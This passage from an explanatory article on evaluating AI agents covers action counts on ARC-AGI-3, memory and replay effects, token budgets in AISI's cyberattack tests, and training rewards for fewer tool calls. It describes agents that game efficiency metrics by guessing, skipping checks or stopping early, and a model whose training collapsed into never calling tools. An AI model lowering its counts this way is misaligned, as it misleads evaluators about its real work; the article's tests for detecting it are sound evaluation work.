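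According to OpenAI, forgetting affects the count. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, each taking at least one character, so the history could hold at most 42 screens. A model that took 94 actions per level, the average human baseline on the public games, would lose its first moves on a level before it was halfway through.

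An agent that forgets what it has learned has to explore again. Suppose it takes eight actions to find out what a game's controls do. Over a six-level game, an agent that remembers the controls uses eight actions on this, while one that forgets them after every level uses 48. The second agent may reason just as well from what it can see.

Forgetting wastes tokens and time as well as actions. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Adapter across the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses. ARC Prize also found that the Adapter runs about 3.7 times as fast overall.

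Memory can change which model looks more efficient. By Faisal's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead in ARC Prize's table of best results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet acknowledges that letting each developer use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

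Over a long run, the count also depends on where it starts. *Schema* includes an example from MazeBench, a three-dimensional puzzle world with 256 rooms. At around action 2,600, the agent learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it, and stored the rule in its program. Almost 25,000 actions later, it entered a new ice maze, added the layout to the program and found a 38-step route to the gem, with all 38 predictions correct.

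The agent collected the gem 42 actions after entering the room, but it had done its exploring earlier, in another room. The model's own conversation history had been condensed at least 20 times since then. Someone who counted only the 42 actions would wrongly conclude that the agent had mastered an ice maze with almost no exploration.

### Replays and earlier exposure

An agent that already has the solution doesn't need to explore. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that replays human play. The program scores 100% on all the public games, with excellent action counts, without doing any reasoning.

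Notes from earlier attempts can have a similar effect, because the count leaves out the exploration that produced them. In ScrambleToolBench, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used close to the minimum number of actions by the fifth task when names stayed fixed. To an evaluator who saw only that task, the agent would appear to know what 28 functions with meaningless names did.

One way to check for replay is to change what each key does. A recorded sequence then fails at once, whereas an agent that learns from feedback needs only a few more actions. ARC Prize instead bases official scores on hidden games, which prevent an agent from replaying a solution, but a model may still be familiar with the type of puzzle. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of grid puzzles, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's correct mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt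 never gave it. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that such puzzles were well represented in the training data.

Similar exposure during training may have helped with ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. *Schema* lists training cutoffs of April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and May 2026 for Claude Opus 5. None of the models it lists with earlier cutoffs scored above 7.8% on the hidden games in the Standard harness. But the later models are also generally more capable, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of exposure. Fable 5, which has a January 2026 cutoff, scored 99.2% on the public games in Schema, so a high score doesn't require training data from after the launch.

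In that case, though, the people who built the harness could study the games and build the solutions into it. This is why ARC Prize lists scores from specially built harnesses separately from official scores, on a community leaderboard that it doesn't normally verify. General advice about ARC-AGI-3 can also raise a model's score without making it better at anything else. In both cases, part of the score measures the designer's intelligence.

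ARC Prize tested how well such harnesses transfer. It hired researchers to build them around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. In this test, as mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had near-complete success on a variant of tr87 and none on bp35, using a harness from Duke University.

*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that performance on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. Only one of the two cases supports this, because the researchers' harness worked almost perfectly on tr87, which they hadn't seen either. The fairer conclusion is that transfer is unreliable, which is still a good reason to keep the scores separate.

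Schema transfers better than ARC Prize's position suggests. It scored 62.9% on bp35 with Opus 4.8 and 93.5% with Fable 5, though its designers had access to that game. DiG-bench provides stronger evidence because its text games look nothing like ARC-AGI-3. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won an average of 19.3 of the 21 public games in Schema over three runs, compared with 8.7 in a basic harness.

Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported Standard and Adapter results side by side. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so its results are better for comparing models. The Adapter results better show what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

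### What to report beside the count

These figures make an action count much easier to interpret:

| Figure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Tokens | Input, output and hidden reasoning tokens, listed separately, and the effort setting |
| Cost | The total for every run, including failures, with the prices used |
| Time | Elapsed time and any time limit |
| Code run | Simulated moves, checks of candidate programs, and processor time |
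| Parallel attempts | The number of attempts, the actions in all of them, and how the evaluator chose the one reported |
| Retained memory | What the harness keeps between actions, levels and runs, and what it drops or condenses |
| Earlier exposure | The model's training cutoff, any notes or recordings it received, and whether the harness's designers had seen the task |

Agents with nearly the same action scores can differ in how many tokens they use. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of an agent toolkit, cites a finding that PRO-LONG scored similarly to Schema and another specialized harness with 17% to 24% as many billed tokens. The makers use PRO-LONG's method in their own product, so an independent comparison would be useful. On DiG-bench, however, Schema cost less than the basic harness, at $3.40 per completed level compared with $4.00.

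For code, the evaluator can put a counter inside the simulator's function for making a move, just as a wrapper counts actions in the real environment. Schema's planner already prints the number of nodes it expands. Processor time is a useful backup because an agent can write a second simulator that the counter doesn't cover.

The number of attempts matters even when the agent makes them one after another. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports an average of 59.4% on the public games for a single pass and 72.5% when counting the best of several runs on each game. Taking the best score can produce such a gain even if the agent learns nothing between runs. If an agent is equally likely to score 40% or 80% on each attempt at a game, it averages 60%, but the better of two attempts averages 70% and the best of five about 79%.

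The report should also describe what the agent receives as input. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20 with several forms of input. Given a grid of numbers, it took 200 to 300 actions and still failed. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a picture, a description of the layout and the ability to run Python, it needed 6. The researcher ran only one trial, so the exact numbers mean little, but a difference this large would outweigh most differences between models.

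Some of these figures may be unavailable for a commercial model. Its developer could run several attempts behind the interface and return only the best move, and the evaluator would see one action. The only clues would be unusually long waits or large bills. The evaluator can still run the agent with and without code execution, or with its memory intact and erased, and report how much the action count changes.

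## Setting action limits and rewarding fewer calls

Besides being observed, the action count can be limited or made part of the reward during training. Both push the agent to act less, but an agent can act less without reasoning any better.

### Two reasons to set a limit

Evaluators limit actions to save money or to prevent brute-force search. ARC-AGI-3 cuts agents off at five times the human median number of actions to save money. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, allows 150 actions per run "to prevent brute force". The prompt shows the agent how many actions remain, and when they run out, the agent can only finish the run.

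A limit prevents brute force only if the task offers far more options than the limit allows. If one of N equally likely options is correct, an agent that guesses blindly without repeats will find it within B tries with probability B / N. With 150 tries, it would open a lock with 1,000 possible codes 15% of the time, and a lock with 100,000 codes 0.15% of the time. A limit on environment actions also doesn't restrict search inside a simulator.

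### Cyber tasks with very large budgets

A tight limit can also stop an agent that is still making progress. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of how much this affects agents carrying out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organization tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed the agent's history during a run so the agent could keep working.

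The newer models kept solving more tasks as the token budget grew, while the older ones gained less. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. Individual runs still cost only about $10 on average and always under $60 at AISI's limit.

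Newer models also do better at a fixed token budget. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI found that GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps within 10 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models then available, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI concludes that fixed budgets can understate what agents, especially the newest ones, can do.

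The effect varies a lot between fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the usual budgets on five other benchmarks with larger ones. These are the average gains for six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
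| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, are unsurprising because the budget less than doubled. HealthBench is the exception, because it gained almost nothing from more than 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

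### Whether a late success counts for less

A model that needs 40 million tokens to break into a system arguably has less skill than one that needs 2 million, and some late successes may come more from persistence than from insight. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and gave credit if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it wasn't. As with the combination lock, being told that an answer is wrong rules out only that answer, so part of the larger gain may come from guessing. Someone who uses the model without an answer key wouldn't get that gain.

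For judging risk, though, the number of turns matters mainly because of its cost. An attack that succeeds on turn 900 is still a success, and the attacker can tell from the target whether an exploit worked. Guessing the answer is also much harder in AISI's cyber tasks, because the agent has to find a hidden string.

Some evidence suggests that long runs involve more than blind search. Extra turns should help any model that guesses, yet older models gained less from them. AISI says that many earlier models plateaued quickly because they struggled to track their progress, recover from failures and plan far ahead. McFadyen and colleagues also tried dividing a fixed budget among several shorter runs, which helped least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment, such as a software project. Independent guesses would do about as well in several short runs as in one long one, so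 agents in the long runs probably built on their earlier results.

A test that allows a thousand turns without penalty may overstate the danger to a monitored network, where hundreds of failed attempts could alert the defenders. For a risk assessment, the limit should roughly reflect how much an attacker could spend and how much attention they could risk attracting. A lower limit can be better for comparing models. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens when estimating the length of tasks that models can handle, because without it the latest models would have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate an estimate. It acknowledges that the cap leads it to understate what the models can do.

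### Telling an agent its budget

Zhao and colleagues tested announced limits on ZebraArena's medium-sized puzzles. The prompt told the agent how many queries it had, and a message after each answer showed how many remained, but nothing stopped the agent from overspending. The tight budget was K\*. The normal budget was about the average number of calls the model had made without a budget, and the relaxed budget was larger. These are the results with four clues missing, with the average number of calls in brackets:

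| Model | No budget | Tight (4) | Normal | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% (14.9) | 97.7% (7.5) | 100.0% (8.5) | 99.4% (8.5) |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.8% (8.4) | 94.2% (7.4) | 98.3% (7.8) | 100.0% (8.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7% (8.9) | 16.2% (4.1) | 66.5% (7.8) | 78.0% (9.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% (7.2) | 12.1% (3.4) | 50.9% (6.7) | 67.6% (8.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% (15.3) | 14.5% (4.6) | 50.0% (13.0) | 60.2% (14.7) |
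| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.4% (5.7) | 12.7% (3.7) | 20.8% (4.2) | 19.7% (3.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.6% (8.0) | 1.7% (3.7) | 8.1% (7.1) | 22.5% (10.0) |

Under the tight budget of four queries, the five models that roughly kept to it lost most of their accuracy, while the two GPT-5 models exceeded it and lost little.

The five models may still have chosen their questions well. As calculated earlier, a fair minimum for these puzzles is closer to seven queries than to four. A puzzle that takes seven perfect yes-or-no questions starts with about 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements. Four answers can divide these into at most 16 groups, so a final guess is right at most 16 / 128 = 12.5% of the time. Four of the five models scored between 12% and 16%, which is close to the best possible score on a typical puzzle with four questions. The four-question limit mainly distinguished the models that obeyed it from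 the two that didn't.

The effect of announcing a budget is clearer when the budget is larger. With an announced budget of 11 queries, GPT-OSS-120B used only 3.8 and solved 19.7% of the puzzles, compared with 32.4% when it had no budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse with a relaxed budget than with none. Zhao and colleagues call this "budget anxiety". The prompt's instruction to make a best guess if queries were running low may have contributed.

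Other models did better with a budget. Llama's accuracy nearly doubled with a budget of 12 queries, perhaps because having a number led it to make more queries. With a budget of 15, GPT-5 made 8.5 calls instead of 14.9 and still solved every puzzle. It made as many effective calls as before, so the calls it dropped were ones that hadn't ruled out any possibilities.

An enforced limit could have different effects. A hard stop after four queries would have cut off GPT-5 too, and its accuracy would probably have fallen along with the others'.

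### Rewarding fewer calls in training

Developers can also train a model to make fewer calls. If the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the answer, a wasted call costs nothing. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, therefore used the reward

r = r_correct × r_tool,

where r_correct is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the simpler of their two versions, an attempt with m calls gets

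r_tool = cos( mπ / (2m + c) ),

where a larger c makes the reward more lenient. With c = 4, their setting for search tasks, a correct answer earns 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four.

The other version compares attempts at the same question. Its target, n, is the fewest calls in any correct attempt so far. When n is above zero, the formula simplifies to

r_tool = sin( πm / (m + n) ),

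which equals 1 when m = n. If n is 2, a correct answer earns 0.87 with four calls and 0.71 with six. If n is 0, the cosine formula applies.

The researchers multiply the two parts of the reward because, when they added them, the model earned more by making fewer calls without finding the answer. Suppose that four calls give an agent a 40% chance of answering correctly and a score of 0.5 for the number of calls. Adding the parts gives an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, but the agent would earn 1 by making no calls and answering wrongly. Multiplying the parts prevents this because a wrong answer then earns nothing.

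However, multiplication still leaves an incentive to guess. Making the four calls now gives an average reward of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Guessing without any calls and being right 25% of the time gives an average of 0.25, so training favours guessing even though it produces fewer correct answers.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the simpler version cut calls on a set of factual questions from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, while accuracy fell only from 44.9% to 44.6%. With the 3B model, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. The headline result is a rise of up to 215% in "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. This ratio can grow without limit as calls approach zero, so it is hard to interpret without the accuracy figure.

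*AdaTIR* (2026), a rival method that accounts for each problem's difficulty, reports a 14.2% drop in accuracy with Wang and colleagues' reward. This matches the relative drop from 23.3% to 20.0% in their own results on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem in a 30-problem mathematics competition.

### A model that stopped calling tools

*CARE-PO*, published in November 2026, trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with Wang and colleagues' method and found a more serious failure. After 300 training steps, the 27B model's tool calls fell to 0.01 per attempt. In a longer run, the 27B model again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training tasks also fell. The 4B and 9B models didn't collapse.

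The moving target helps explain this. A single lucky answer without a call sets n to 0 for that question, and after that, a correct attempt that uses a tool earns less than a correct guess. Training also relies on differences between attempts at the same question, so once no attempt uses a tool, the model gets no evidence that a call would have helped.

*CARE-PO* instead gives each task a reference budget B that never changes during training. To set it, a judge model takes a successful run from an existing dataset and reduces it to the essential steps. The number of steps becomes B, and the judge also lists the evidence that the steps require. The reward is

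R = [c + (1 − c) · b · Cov] × [1 + 0.5 · tanh( γ(1 − u) )],

u = (calls + repeated calls) / B + (1 − Cov),

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, Cov is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found, b is the partial credit for a failed attempt (at most 0.3), and γ sets the price of a call. Repeated calls count twice, and missing evidence costs as much as extra calls. With B = 4 and γ = 1, the rewards are:

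| Attempt | u | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 calls, all the evidence | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Correct, 4 calls, all the evidence | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 8 calls, all the evidence | 2 | 0.62 |
| Correct guess, no calls | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, 4 calls, all the evidence | 1 | At most 0.30 |
| Wrong guess, no calls | 1 | 0 |

A correct guess earns no more than a correct answer that uses the whole budget. In the earlier example, the agent that is right 40% of the time after four calls now has an expected reward of at least 0.4 if it finds all the evidence, while guessing still gives 0.25. Lucky guesses can't lower B either.

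*CARE-PO* also adds the successful run from the dataset to each group of eight attempts, so that there is always an attempt with tool calls to compare with the model's own. With all these changes, the 27B model settled at about three calls per attempt over 1,000 training steps. The paper doesn't test the changes separately at that size, so it's unclear how much of the protection comes from the fixed budget.

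The researchers then tested the models on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants that requires web searches, code and files. A tag in the prompt selects low or high effort, and training made calls more expensive at low effort. The table gives success rates, with average calls in brackets:

| Model size | Before training | Wang and colleagues' method | *CARE-PO*, low effort | *CARE-PO*, high effort |
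|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
| 9B | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
| 27B | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

The figures for the 27B model with Wang and colleagues' method come from a version saved before the collapse. Stating a budget in the prompt did worse than training. It lowered the untrained 9B model's success rate to 35.4% and raised its calls slightly, to 8.5.

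More than half of the 9B model's reduction in calls at low effort came from runs that would previously have reached the 20-call cap, and almost all of those runs had failed anyway. A judge model classified 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as adding nothing new, and 21% as necessary. After training, the 9B model did worse on four sets of shorter research questions. On one, its success rate at low effort fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

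### Lowering the count without reasoning better

An agent can lower its action count by skipping checks, guessing, batching calls or stopping early. A lower count at the same success rate doesn't rule these out, so an evaluator has to test for each.

On one GAIA question, *CARE-PO*'s 27B model answered correctly with three calls at low effort and seven at high effort. The four extra calls were all checks. An evaluator can measure the value of checks by planting errors, for example by making the first search result wrong in a tenth of the tasks, and counting how many the agent catches. For code, hidden tests serve the same purpose. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) found that shorter interactions on coding tasks sometimes ended with an incorrect patch, while some longer ones produced a correct patch only after further revision.

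Evaluators can detect guessing by changing a fact, such as a date or a price, in the documents that the agent needs to consult. If the agent still gives the original answer, it didn't get that answer from the documents. An easier check is to use the log to count the correct answers that the agent gave without seeing the necessary evidence.

Comparing the number of turns with the number of environment actions shows whether an agent is batching several calls into one turn. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) sets one cap on the calls within a turn and another on the number of turns. An evaluator can rerun the tasks with one call per turn to see whether the agent's advantage disappears.

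Repeating the short runs with a higher step limit tests for early stopping. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) repeated every run in which a memory-search agent had made exactly two retrieval calls under a low step limit, raising the limit to six steps. For Qwen3-8B, the share of all runs that gave a wrong answer within the evaluation's call budget fell from 38.5% to 9.6%. The share that went over the budget rose from zero to 37.7%, and overall success rose by only 1.7 points. Most of the wrong answers under the low limit had therefore come from unfinished searches.

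Early stopping also tends to reduce accuracy most on hard tasks. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found that when prompts discouraged tool calls, accuracy fell much more per saved call on hard tasks than on easy ones. Even when Qwen3-14B reasoned before each decision, it lost 34.7 points of accuracy per saved call on hard tasks and 6.6 on easy ones.

### Choosing a limit

An evaluator can choose a limit by running a pilot:

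1. Run the agents on a sample of tasks with a generous cap, and don't tell them what it is.
2. For each lower limit, calculate the share of runs that had already succeeded by that point.
3. Plot success against the number of actions, with each doubling the same distance apart, and find where the curve flattens.
4. Run the blind but tidy control described earlier under the same limits.
5. In the full evaluation, report success at several limits, along with the share of runs that reached each one.

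McFadyen and colleagues measure flatness by the growth over the last doubling,

g = (y(cap) − y(cap / 2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where y is the success rate in percent. They call growth weak when g is below 1 point per tenfold increase. Here is an invented pilot with 400 runs. To keep the arithmetic simple, each success comes exactly at one of the limits shown:

| Limit | Runs solved | Success | g | Actions per success |
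|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 5% | – | 500 |
| 50 | 120 | 30% | 83 | 163 |
| 100 | 184 | 46% | 53 | 182 |
| 200 | 200 | 50% | 13 | 276 |
| 400 | 201 | 50.25% | 0.8 | 473 |

The curve is nearly flat beyond 200 actions, so 200 is a reasonable limit for measuring what the agent can do. With fewer than about 330 runs, a single late success would push g above 1, so this threshold is unreliable in a small pilot.

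Someone who wants to save money might set the limit at 50 actions. Irregular recommends looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at low limits because few short runs succeed, and it eventually rises again at higher limits because failing runs continue for longer. If every action costs the same, the cost per success in this pilot is lowest at a limit of 50 actions, but that limit would miss 80 of the 200 successes that come within 200 actions.

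The blind control shows whether the limit also rules out brute force. If each task had 1,000 equally likely options, the control would solve 20% of the tasks within 200 actions. Adding options is a better remedy than lowering the limit, because a lower limit would also cut off capable agents.

In *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step research, success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 tool calls but hardly changed at 15. Failures from running out of calls also fell sharply between 5 and 10, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. Success can also level off because of a time limit or a harness that loses the record of earlier work, and the evaluator should check for both before concluding that more actions wouldn't help.

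Evaluators can save a lot of money by calculating results for lower limits from finished runs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint international testing exercise, simulated limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens this way. *OfficeTown* (2026) reports results at 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns from the same runs. If the agent will know its limit in deployment, evaluators should run it again at each limit, because announced budgets changed the models' behaviour in ZebraArena.

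Yang and colleagues recommend comparing agents by their success at the same cost or by their cost at a similar level of success. Even then, testing at a single step limit may not be enough. In *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on three-dimensional scenes, overall scores rose by 12 to 28 points as the limit increased from 10 to 150 steps, and the ranking of the agents changed.
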